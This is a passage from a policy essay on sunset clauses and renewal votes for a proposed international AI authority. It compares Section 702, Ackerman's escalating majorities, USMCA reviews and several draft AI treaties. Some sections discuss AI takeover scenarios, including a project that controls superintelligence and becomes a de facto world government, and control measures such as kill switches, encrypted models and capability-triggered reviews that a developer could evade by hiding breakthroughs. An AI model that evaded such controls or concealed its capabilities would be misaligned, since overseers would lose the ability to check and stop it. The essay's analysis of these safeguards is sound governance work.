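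By early June, Senate leaders hoped for a bipartisan three-year deal. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats said they would rather let the programme lapse than hand it to him. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up a long-term renewal, with seven Republicans opposed, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the section expired the next day. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that Trump then refused to approve any renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

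Some of those who voted no had wanted a warrant requirement for years. But the deciding votes against the deal came from members who supported the programme and objected to the person who would run it. As with UN missions, the renewal was decided by an issue other than the work itself.

Surveillance did not stop, because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. The court had approved the programme for a year in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) notes that Yahoo refused to comply during the gap in 2008, when a similar clause applied, and the court ordered it to. Congress later strengthened the wording, and companies that refuse now face fines of at least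 $250,000 a day. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports a warning from Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, that nobody had tested this arrangement in court. Given the Yahoo case, that warning was too strong.

The clause made the lapse much less dangerous, but it also weakened the deadline. If Congress passed nothing in June, the same surveillance would continue for nine more months, an outcome Romer and Rosenthal would call the reversion point. Members could therefore vote no without much fear of the consequences, and afterwards they had little reason to hurry. By July, Roll Call reported, Congress had moved on to other business. A similar clause in the Coal and Steel treaty might have saved the European Commission's fine on the Italian steelmakers.

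Supporters now want to renew Section 702 before a Democratic Congress takes over in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Himes, who is in line to chair the committee, as saying it will be "a very different 702" if Congress waits. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil society groups have objected that this would avoid a proper debate, and as of 18 November members had not settled the question, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

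### Ackerman's escalating majorities

Emergency powers often last for years despite having short terms. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, and *Permanent Emergency* describes how its parliament's yearly renewals became routine. In his 2004 essay *The Emergency Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed as a remedy that each extension should need a larger majority than the last.

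After a major terrorist attack, the president could act alone for a week or two while Congress met. The emergency would then continue only with these votes:

| Extension | Support needed | Votes that block it in a chamber of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every further two months | 80% | 21 |

An ordinary sunset clause lets the same majority renew a power indefinitely, whereas Ackerman's rule requires the government to win more support from its opponents for each renewal. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which parliament can extend an emergency the first time by a simple majority but needs 60 per cent for later extensions.

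One objection is that, six months after an attack, 21 members out of 100 could end a power the country still needs, against the votes of the other 79. Ackerman replied that a government could still win 80 per cent of the vote if terrorists kept striking. He also expected the rule to restrain a government from the start, since a president who abused the power would lose the votes needed to keep it. Opposition members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, so they would have the information to judge. In *This Is Not a War*, he accepted the risk of ending an emergency too soon because he thought the "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights" was the greater danger.

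French experience supports his first reply. In July 2016, days after a lorry attack killed 86 people in Nice, the National Assembly extended France's state of emergency by 489 votes to 26. That is about 95 per cent, so the highest of Ackerman's thresholds would not have stopped it. But French experience also shows that an escalating threshold does little if an ordinary majority can put similar powers into permanent law. By the time the emergency ended in 2017, parliament had already done this with versions of several emergency powers.

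Section 702 shows how much difference the rule could make to a power that divides legislators. Suppose Congress had needed a simple majority in 2008, 60 per cent in 2012, 70 per cent in 2018 and 80 per cent in 2024. The House's 72 per cent in 2012 would have been enough, but with its 61 per cent in 2018 the programme would have lapsed eight years earlier than it did. Ackerman designed the rule for emergencies lasting months, not for a permanent intelligence programme, and members might have voted differently under it. But to reach 70 per cent in 2018, the government would probably have had to make more concessions to critics.

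### What does not carry over to international bodies

A national legislature can undo a mistake far more easily than a group of states can. Congress could restore Section 702 at any time by passing a bill, with any new limits it chose. Texas could abolish its lottery commission and give the lottery to another department in the same law. States that let an international body lapse may have to negotiate a new agreement, which some of their parliaments may have to ratify. In the meantime, the body's work may go undone, as in Yemen.

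The legal powers that remain after expiry also differ. American agencies can still ask for individual warrants under the rest of the surveillance act if the court's orders run out in March 2027, but inspectors may have no other legal right to enter a site once their inspectorate's mandate lapses.

A transition clause is also less effective between states. The American one works because a court can order a company to obey and fine it heavily if it refuses. Drafters of a treaty could copy the wording so that inspections already under way continued after an expiry date, but usually no court could compel a government to admit the inspectors. A wind-down period is easier to copy because it mostly needs money and staff, though a host government could still cut it short, as Mali's could have.

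The most important difference is that a single member can veto the renewal of some international bodies. It took 218 members of the House to defeat the last extension of Section 702, whereas Russia alone ended the panel on North Korea. The Texas figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a body would survive if any one of several members could block its renewal.

Ackerman's idea of escalating majorities would also add little where a member has a veto. The Security Council could raise the votes needed for a renewal from nine to twelve, which is 80 per cent of its members, but any permanent member could still block the renewal alone. A body that works by consensus already has the highest possible threshold. Escalating majorities make sense only where members decide by vote and none has a veto, and founders might set up an AI authority that way.

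## What do proposals for an international AI authority say about how long it should last?

Nobody has founded an international AI authority, but researchers have drafted several agreements that would create one. Two have no end date. A third describes its arrangements as interim but sets no consequence if members fail to replace them. A fourth would limit AI training for five years. China has launched an international AI organisation, but its listed functions do not include restricting what developers build.

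### Four drafts and the powers they would grant

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States and its allies build advanced AI together, and he includes a short draft treaty. The project would hire one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would need the project's approval to train any other AI system using more than 10^27 calculations.

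The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it is safe to do so. One of its drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, monitor those above 10^22, track AI chips and restrict some research. The institute's other draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), has similar aims but would set up a larger organisation, modelled on the OPCW, that could carry out inspections at short notice.

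*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also starts from a cap on the computing power used in training, but focuses on how the cap should end.

| Draft | Term | If members decide nothing | Scheduled review | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project (Forethought) | Interim; lasting terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner | Not stated | None | Members with two-thirds of the votes |
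| US–China coalition (Scher and colleagues) | Unlimited | It continues | Every three years | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Superintelligence treaty (If Anyone Builds It) | Unlimited | It continues | Every three years | All parties, with none objecting |
| Training cap (Finke) | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | It seems to end | None, but parties must try to agree within five years on how to loosen the cap | Not stated |

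Some of the gaps may be oversights. MacAskill calls his plan a work in progress and is sure that many of the details are wrong. The superintelligence treaty's drafters say they are not experts in international law.

### MacAskill's interim clause

MacAskill's draft requires members to make "definitive arrangements" no more than five years after AGI is developed, or in 2045 if that is sooner. The 2045 deadline would apply if AGI arrived after 2040 or never.

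He wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. A companion note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), adds that "explicitly interim governance arrangements" are more desirable because the first project to build AGI might turn into a de facto world government.

The draft does not specify what happens if the date passes without an agreement. MacAskill took Intelsat as his model, but his draft lacks Intelsat's timetable for negotiations and its rule that the interim terms stay in force until new ones replace them. The general law of treaties would probably apply instead. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty ends as its own terms provide or when all the parties consent. A member could argue that an "interim" arrangement must end eventually, but the draft has no provision that ends it, so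 the project would probably continue on its original terms.

Members might also disagree about when the five years began. An expert committee would decide "if necessary" whether AGI exists, but the draft does not specify who would appoint the committee. MacAskill's definition is also demanding. It seems to cover plumbing and nursing as well as office work, so AI could transform research and warfare well before it met the definition. The Climate Investment Funds' unused sunset clause had a similar weakness. The 2045 date limits this problem because members could not dispute whether it had arrived.

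### Who could block the lasting terms?

Votes in MacAskill's project would be based on ownership. The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founding members would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, such as those that had not tried to train very large models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies.

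The draft does not specify how members would adopt the lasting terms. If they amended the treaty, which would take two-thirds of the votes, the United States could block the change, because all other members combined would own only 48%. If they negotiated a new treaty instead, the United States could refuse to join, and half of the project's computing power would be on American territory. The United States would have some reason to delay, as it did in the Intelsat talks, because the interim terms would let it pass any ordinary decision alone.

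The United States might be able to set the lasting terms alone. Companies that bought equity would get no votes, and it is unclear whether the draft's "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all equity or only of voting equity. If it means all equity, the United States and the other eight founders would together hold 67%, which is just enough. If it means voting equity, the United States would hold 52 of 67 points, or about 78%, before any country outside the founding group had a vote. It would keep a two-thirds majority until those countries held more than 11 points.

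In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which is six of the nine. The United States would therefore need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block it. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Negotiators who started from the appendix could therefore give the United States far more control over the successor agreement than it would have under the summary's rule.

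Under the summary's plan, the other founders would also have some leverage outside the voting rules. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models so that unlocking them required two-thirds of the founders. Four founders could then refuse to unlock a model until the United States agreed to new terms. The draft treaty also omits both measures.

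### Two halts with no end date

Scher and colleagues expect their halt on superintelligence to last as long as the safety problems take to solve, "potentially decades". According to Finke, they have suggested conditions for ending it, including a scientific consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. But the agreement's article on duration contains no such condition. It gives the agreement unlimited duration, so the halt would end only if the coalition's Executive Council chose to end it.

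The Council's first members would be the United States and China. Amendments would need a consensus of the Council, so either country could block a change to the limits, as could any country that later joined the Council. The other parties could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

Scher and colleagues chose consensus to make the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". Requiring consensus would also make it hard to strengthen the main articles. They try to solve this by letting a technical body change definitions and methods, subject to the Council's veto.

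Under the institute's other draft, one-third of the parties would have to support considering an amendment, and all would then have to accept it. There would be a quicker route for amendments recommended by the organisation's council, which would pass unless a party rejected them within 90 days. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for strict rules, but that treaty's amendment rule is much less strict, requiring approval from a majority of its parties, including the nuclear-armed ones.

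Both drafts provide for a review conference after three years and every three years after that. Their drafters chose a shorter interval than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five years because AI changes quickly, and they say it may need to be shorter still. Neither conference could change the main articles on its own.

The drafters also expect review conferences to help strengthen agreements that are hard to amend, as they believe those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have done. The treaty's recent conferences give little support for this. A failed review could do more harm in an AI agreement than in the treaty, because better algorithms and data let developers get more from the same computing power. If nobody changes it, a limit on training calculations that was strict in the first year might allow dangerous systems by the sixth. Partly for this reason, both drafts restrict research into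 better algorithms and provide for regular tests of new models.

### Leaving without escaping the limits

Under both drafts from the institute, a state could withdraw by giving twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms control treaties often contain similar wording. Unusually, the drafts would also require the state to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips during those twelve months.

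A state that withdrew could still face "protective actions" under the drafts if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes as a last resort. The state would therefore lose its say over the limits but still be subject to them. Survival clauses in investment treaties also bind states that have left, but only for a fixed period.

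Scher and colleagues say that withdrawal has to be difficult because one country's exit could restart a race. They concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is even harder to imagine other states confiscating chips from the United States or China, whose departure would matter most.

### An emergency power that lasts thirty days

The proposed superintelligence treaty contains one sunset clause. If waiting would create a security risk, the organisation's director-general could immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

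The council would have 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but no member would have a veto. It would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could keep an emergency limit in force. If the council did not approve the limit, the previous one would return and the organisation would carry on as before. A lapse would therefore do much less damage than closing a whole inspectorate, although it could still be serious if the director-general was right about the danger.

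The council could also approve ordinary technical changes by majority, again with as few as six votes. The director-general proposes these changes, which could include raising the limit on training. The unanimity rule for amendments therefore protects the organisation's structure and purposes better than it protects the training limit, the number that matters most to developers. The council appoints the director-general by a two-thirds vote for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss the director-general by the same majority.

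### Finke's five-year cap

Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power used to train an AI system. The cap would rise in steps as AI became safer to develop, and Finke asks what should trigger each step. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

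Finke then compared several possible triggers. A fixed date is easy to check and has many precedents, but it is a poor guide to whether the risk has fallen. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI would be a much better guide, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement to allow time to work out a measure. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would need the parties' approval, because some governments will be more worried about AI than others and may not trust the organisation to choose for them. If the parties could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

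It is not entirely clear what would happen if the signatories could not agree on an extension, but the agreement would presumably lapse, since Finke writes that it "should end after 5 years". NATO has 32 members, so if an extension needed everyone's consent, any one of 33 governments could end the cap by refusing. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could be empowered to accept the conditions if unanimity seems unlikely, but does not discuss whether that group could also extend the agreement. The proposal also does not cover amendments or a second extension.

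A party could also leave on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a data centre for frontier AI. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would need to be free to respond in time. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months to allow time to remove a departing country's chips. Finke's shorter period makes the agreement easier to join, but it might also let a powerful government threaten the others before the expiry date.

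Forethought has also published an idea for a much shorter measure. When AI passed certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and bring other countries together to draft treaties. According to the series summary, it is unclear whether enforcement would work. The timetable also looks very optimistic, since Intelsat's members took more than two years from the start of their conference to agree on one text.

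### China's new organisation

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is further along than any of these drafts. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 6 November, China's legislature decided to ratify the agreement, according to a text carried by Beijing Daily. Three days later, Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO now had 38 founding members.

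According to the law professor Magliveras (2026), the agreement gives WAICO the job of helping members develop civilian AI, share technology and coordinate their rules and technical standards. WAICO's council decides by consensus or, if every effort to reach consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, so if all 38 founding members ratified, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 votes could carry a decision.

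Magliveras does not mention an end date, a scheduled review or an amendment procedure in WAICO's founding agreement. If the agreement has no end date, WAICO will continue by default, like most organisations that states found by treaty. Its survival would then depend on whether enough countries join and pay their contributions. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and a member can leave with at least a year's notice. Magliveras thinks WAICO's future would be in doubt if membership failed to grow.

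In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes a stronger WAICO that could set binding safety standards for high-risk AI and monitor whether states comply. States would first sign a general framework convention and then add protocols on particular subjects as they reached agreement. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a similar structure in 2024 for its Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges.

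Huang does not address how long the organisation should last, how often members should review it or who could amend its founding treaty. But a framework convention with separate protocols would make it easier to set different terms for different powers. Huang suggests separate voting rules for some protocols, including one for a centre that tests advanced AI models. States could also give a protocol its own end date and leave the framework convention open-ended, so that a failed renewal would end one power without closing the organisation.

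## Should a powerful AI authority expire unless its members renew it?

The draft treaties differ on duration partly because their drafters have different fears. Those who want to halt superintelligence worry that the halt will end too soon, while MacAskill, who wants a joint project to build AGI, worries that the first arrangement will become permanent. A single end date for the whole authority can't address both concerns. Founders could address them better by making the inspectors permanent, letting the strongest powers expire unless renewed, and holding each renewal vote years before the expiry date. These measures would still fail if a state or the authority itself became strong enough to ignore the vote.

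### The case for an end date

The founders of an AI authority would be writing rules for technology that does not exist yet, and Koremenos's model predicts that states will want a limited term in that situation. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, add that people will design much better lasting arrangements once they have had more time to think and have advanced AI to help them.

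MacAskill and Hadshar also worry about entrenchment. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems far ahead of everyone else's. It might be able to build an army, disarm other countries and stop rivals from catching up. The project would then be a world government, even though nobody had decided to create one. They call this scenario speculative, and it depends on how fast, long-lasting and concentrated the progress is.

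The main proposed protection against a leader seizing power is to put several democracies in charge. If a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to seize power, the chance that four such leaders all want to is 0.16% (0.2^4). But this assumes that their ambitions are unrelated and that a takeover would need all four. In MacAskill's draft, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone, so for those decisions the risk stays at 20%. An end date for the authority would help, provided renewal needed other members' consent.

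Even if an authority only restricted AI and did not own a superintelligence, officials who knew where every advanced chip was could abuse their position, for example by going easy on one country's companies. Scher and colleagues list "the threat of authoritarianism enabled by the agreement" as a subject for later work.

A temporary grant of power is also easier to agree on, as Intelsat's was in 1964. But both sides then expected the American lead to shrink. If the leading state in AI expects its lead to grow, it will expect to need its partners less each year, so it has less reason to promise to give up control later. It might agree to renegotiate with no conditions attached, but the weaker members should be wary of that offer because the leading state would be in a stronger position by then.

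### What a lapse would set free

The lapse of an AI halt could be far more dangerous than the lapse of a peacekeeping mandate, which sends the troops home. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, Article I forbids parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. If that agreement had an end date and nobody renewed it, the prohibition and the monitoring would both end on that date.

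National laws would reduce the effect of the authority's expiry in some countries, because a ban passed by a parliament would normally stay in force until the parliament repealed it. But these laws would do little to restrain a government that wanted to join an AI race. Computing power might also have built up during the halt. If the stock of chips had doubled every year, developers would have 32 times as many chips after five years as when the halt began.

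States could start cheating well before the expiry date. Suppose that an agreement has five-year terms and collapses once anyone cheats, and that cheating is worth as much to a member as three more years of the working agreement. A member that is sure the next renewal will fail does better to cheat as soon as fewer than three years remain, which is just after the second year of the term.

If it thinks each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, it expects another twenty years beyond the current term (5 × 0.8/0.2), so it would lose more than it gained by cheating, even on the last day. At 30%, it expects only about two more years (5 × 0.3/0.7), and cheating becomes worthwhile about ten months before the term ends. Below 37.5%, cheating becomes worthwhile at some point before the term ends.

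In this simple model, an expiry date causes a race only when members expect renewal to fail. A credible threat to block renewal could therefore start a race by itself. If a member could gain a permanent advantage over every rival by cheating, that might be worth far more to it than three years of cooperation. But that temptation would strain an open-ended agreement too.

A deadline would also let members demand concessions in return for renewal, as the United States did over Lebanon and Russia did over the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. This tactic would work even better with an AI authority, because the other members would be more afraid of letting it lapse.

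### Bargains that need uncertainty

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse compares them to home insurance, which an owner can't buy after lightning has struck the house. The United States and China might agree to share future resources while each thinks the other could win a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Once one of them was sure of winning, it would have much less reason to share.

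In Moorhouse's example, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each government cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An even chance of winning or losing is therefore worth only as much to each government as a guaranteed 100 units, and both would much prefer to take 5,000 each.

The same assumptions can be used to work out what happens as the odds change:

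| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the weaker side could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 90% | About 3,980 | About 6,020 |
| 99% | About 9,120 | About 880 |
| 99.9% | About 9,910 | About 90 |

Suppose the two sides agree on an equal split at even odds, and the agreement expires when the stronger side's chance has reached 99%. The weaker side's share would fall from 5,000 to at most 880. In the earlier illustration of Koremenos's model, renegotiation protected the unlucky state because it led to an equal split. Renegotiation gives that protection only while the lucky state still needs the other's cooperation.

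This is a good argument against an end date only if a permanent promise would hold. At 99%, the stronger side values breaking away at 9,120 units and keeping its word at 5,000. Moorhouse accepts that reputation and sanctions would not restrain it, and suggests that the two powers could instead grow at the same pace, each watching the other and able to retaliate. Moorhouse also mentions an expiry date as one way to make a deal more modest where enforcement is weak.

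Founders could make some commitments permanent and let others expire. Promises about how to share the benefits of AI, or not to use it against other members, should have no end date because they are a form of insurance. Powers to restrict what people build are not insurance, so they can expire. For mistakes in the permanent promises, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the same paper, suggests a way to void deals that were "clearly misconceived at the time". A state would then have to show that the original deal was a mistake, which is harder than showing that it could now get a better one.

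### Could a vote still bind the strongest party?

When a mandate lapses, the body loses its legal authority, but somebody still has to make it stop operating. Members could do that fairly easily if the authority only carried out inspections, because it would need their money and visas. Mali's government ended a much larger UN mission by withdrawing its cooperation.

A project that owned the world's most capable AI might not need its members. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that it could keep operating regardless of what the treaty required, unless other countries acted quickly. A leading state that took over the project's data centres on its own territory could do the same.

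The members' votes therefore matter most before anyone has a decisive lead. MacAskill's draft gives members too long, because they could wait until five years after AGI to settle the lasting terms. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, five years would bring at least as much change as fifty ordinary years, the full term of the European Coal and Steel Community. Members would do better to begin negotiating before AGI and finish soon after it.

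Other countries also have more to bargain with early on. MacAskill's proposal lists threats they could make, such as withholding chips and the machines that make them, closing their markets to American AI, or starting a rival project. All of these threats would weaken if the leading state's AI could design and build replacements.

### Early renewal in the North American trade agreement

The United States, Mexico and Canada have tried to avoid last-minute renewals in their trade agreement, the USMCA, which in July 2020 replaced an agreement with no end date. American negotiators first proposed that the USMCA expire after five years unless renewed. One of them argued that countries need political pressure to update an agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Canada and Mexico objected that businesses would not invest with so little certainty.

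The three governments settled on a sixteen-year term with a joint review in the sixth year. Under Article 34.7, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), each head of government must then confirm in writing whether they want another sixteen years. The extension is automatic if all three do; otherwise, the agreement continues for the rest of its term, with a review every year. The three leaders can also extend it at any time by exchanging letters.

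The first review took place on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico asked for the extension, but the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", citing its trade deficits and what it saw as the agreement's shortcomings. All existing rights and tariff preferences stayed in force, but the agreement will expire on 1 July 2036 unless all three countries agree to extend it (White & Case, *USMCA 2026 Joint Review*, 2026). As of 18 November, the United States had not changed its position. Percival (2026) reported in *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back".

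Christopher Sands and Maricarmen Barron Esper judged the review "a procedural success", a verdict Sands discussed in a Brookings interview. That seems right, since the refusal interrupted nothing and left ten years to negotiate, a period that will include two more American presidential elections.

The extra time helps only if governments change their minds. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that five members each have a 5% chance of vetoing a renewal. A single vote on the last day would fail about 23% of the time. With one vote in year six and ten more at yearly intervals, the chance of the agreement expiring would be less than one in a million if each member made a new, independent decision every year. If no member changed its mind, the chance would still be about 23%.

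Scheduling the renewal decision early did not stop the United States from refusing to renew as a way to seek concessions. It may even have made refusing more attractive, because the American government could say no without risking an immediate collapse. The remaining ten years are not guaranteed either, because any party can leave with six months' notice. Mexico's economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, therefore understated the risk when he said before the review that the "worst-case scenario is that it continues for 10 years", according to Xinhua's *Mexico to formally seek 16-year USMCA extension* (2026). In August the United States also put 50% tariffs on some Canadian products while the agreement was still in force.

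For an AI authority, a renewal vote that can fail safely would be worth having, even if members used it to bargain. But ten years is a very long time to keep the same terms for AI.

### Permanent inspectors and expiring powers

The most direct way to make a lapse less dangerous is to let only part of the mandate expire. The authority could keep its inspectors, its register of advanced chips and its duty to publish its findings indefinitely, but members would have to renew its power to stop a training run or disable a data centre.

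If those powers lapsed but inspection continued, members would still know who was building what. That would make a secret head start harder to gain and give the others time to respond. It would not stop a government that was willing to race openly, and news of a rival's large training run could make everyone else speed up. Permanent inspection would also leave some risk of abuse by officials, although information about chips is less dangerous than the power to switch them off.

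Founders could add a narrower mandate that takes effect if the full one lapses. For example, the limit on training might remain while the authority loses its power to change it. As Romer and Rosenthal recommended, this moves the reversion point (what members are left with if renewal fails) away from zero, which reduces what a member can gain by threatening to block renewal.

The fallback has to be chosen carefully, because members may never replace it. One that lies between the members' preferences is safe but tends to last. In the earlier example, a strict state wanted 100 inspections a year and a lenient one wanted 40. If the fallback is 70, the strict state will veto anything lower and the lenient state will veto anything higher, so it stays. A fallback that nobody likes, such as 120, would give them a reason to negotiate, because both would gain from a cut.

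The transition clause in Section 702 involved the same trade-off, since it made the lapse safer but renewal less urgent.

### Voting rules and evidence

Requiring a larger majority for each successive renewal, as Ackerman proposed for emergency powers, would make it harder for an authority to entrench itself. In an authority with forty members, equal votes and no vetoes, blocking a renewal would take 17 votes if it needed 60% support, but only 9 if it needed 80%.

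The rule would work differently where votes depend on ownership. With 52% of the votes, as in MacAskill's draft, the United States would need 8 more percentage points to reach a 60% threshold and 28 to reach 80%. It could no longer renew the powers it favours alone, but it could still block any renewal it disliked. Rising thresholds would also make members less confident that the next renewal would pass, which starts the race in the simple model above. Raising the threshold only once, and only for powers that have a tolerable fallback, would be safer.

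Members also need evidence before they vote. The authority could give an independent team access to its confidential files, have it report six months before the vote, and guarantee members its full findings. US law similarly requires the US trade representative to ask for public comments at least 270 days before a six-year review of the trade agreement, and to report to Congress at least 180 days before the review with an assessment, exact recommendations and a position on renewal.

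In December 2025 the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the relevant committees privately and published only his opening remarks. He said the meetings satisfied the legal requirements, but some members of Congress wanted a written report. An AI treaty should therefore require a written report from a named author, and perhaps postpone the vote if the report does not arrive. Postponement is safe only if the vote is scheduled long before the expiry date, because otherwise a member could make the authority expire by obstructing the reviewers.

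Even a good report could not stop governments from voting on unrelated grounds, as some legislators did over Section 702, but it would make their reasons easier to question.

### Who holds the chips and the models?

When the Coal and Steel Community expired, it left €1.6 billion, and there was some confusion about who could manage the money. A joint AI project might leave the most powerful AI model in the world. Its founders would need to agree on who would hold the model if the project lapsed, and that agreement would have to remain in force after the project's other agreements ended.

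MacAskill's plan for encrypted models and shared kill switches is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after AGI. Founders could also make each unlocking temporary, so that a model would stop working unless two-thirds of the founding members approved its use every three months. Access to the model would then expire by default, as the legal mandate would, and nobody would have to take a working model away from a government that wanted to keep it.

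The arrangement has serious weaknesses. A model has to be unlocked to be used, and whoever controls the building might copy it while it is unlocked. A government could also cut a data centre off from the outside world before anyone used a kill switch. Four of the nine founders could stop the project every three months, which brings back the problem of concessions.

Custody of chips is simpler. Under a halt, large clusters could stay sealed in monitored buildings for a year after a lapse while members tried to agree on new terms. The seals could not force a government to keep its chips switched off, but if it broke them, the others would find out quickly and have some time to respond.

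### How long should a term be?

AI can change a great deal during a mandate of ordinary length. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced the benchmark and reported a top score of 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

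AI's success rate on the index's projects rose from about 2.5% to 41% in the thirteen months after October 2025. A five-year mandate signed that month would still have had 47 months to run. The odds of success rose about 27-fold, and another rise of that size would bring the success rate to about 95% by the end of 2027. This is only a rough guide, because the remaining projects may be harder and the index measures paid work rather than danger. But it suggests that members should review any technical limit at least once a year.

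A new mandate can take years to negotiate. Intelsat's members needed almost four years from the opening of their conference to bring the lasting terms into force. A one-year term would therefore keep an AI authority's members negotiating constantly, while a ten-year term would leave its rules out of date. Members could avoid both problems by adjusting the limits every year by an ordinary vote and voting on the authority's powers every two or three years, always with about four years left before those powers expire.

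A fixed expiry date leaves no dispute about when the authority's mandate ends, but it doesn't move when AI progress speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many institutions have rigid schedules that could fall behind that progress.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical staff on a US government AGI project report to its leaders at regular intervals, and also whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor or a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and AI companies already use it to decide when to test their models again. Hastings-Woodhouse gives their thresholds as a twofold increase at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind.

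MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that effective compute for the main stage of training was growing more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold a year, it doubles in 3.6 months, quadruples in 7.2 and grows sixfold in 9.3. If progress became twice as fast, those intervals would halve with no need to amend the treaty.

Reviews triggered by a new AI capability are easier to manipulate than reviews on fixed dates. The developer usually runs the tests and knows the results first, so a leading state could hide a breakthrough or argue about whether it counts. A trigger should therefore bring a review forward but never end a mandate. A false alarm would then only lead to an unnecessary meeting, and if a developer hid a breakthrough, the next scheduled review would still take place.

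### A worked calendar

A hypothetical authority starts work on 1 April 2030 with forty members, each with one vote and no veto. Its inspectors, chip register and custody of models are permanent, and changing them takes 32 votes. Its powers to halt training runs, disable chips and adjust the limit on training expire after six years unless members renew them. The first renewal needs 24 votes, and every later one needs 28.

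| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2031 | Independent reviewers publish their report |
| 1 April 2032 | First renewal vote; if it passes, a new six-year term starts that day |
| 1 April 2033, 2034 and 2035 | Further votes, if the first one failed |
| 31 March 2036 | The powers expire if no vote has passed |
| From 1 April 2036 | Fallback: the permanent functions continue, and the training limit falls to a third of its level every year |

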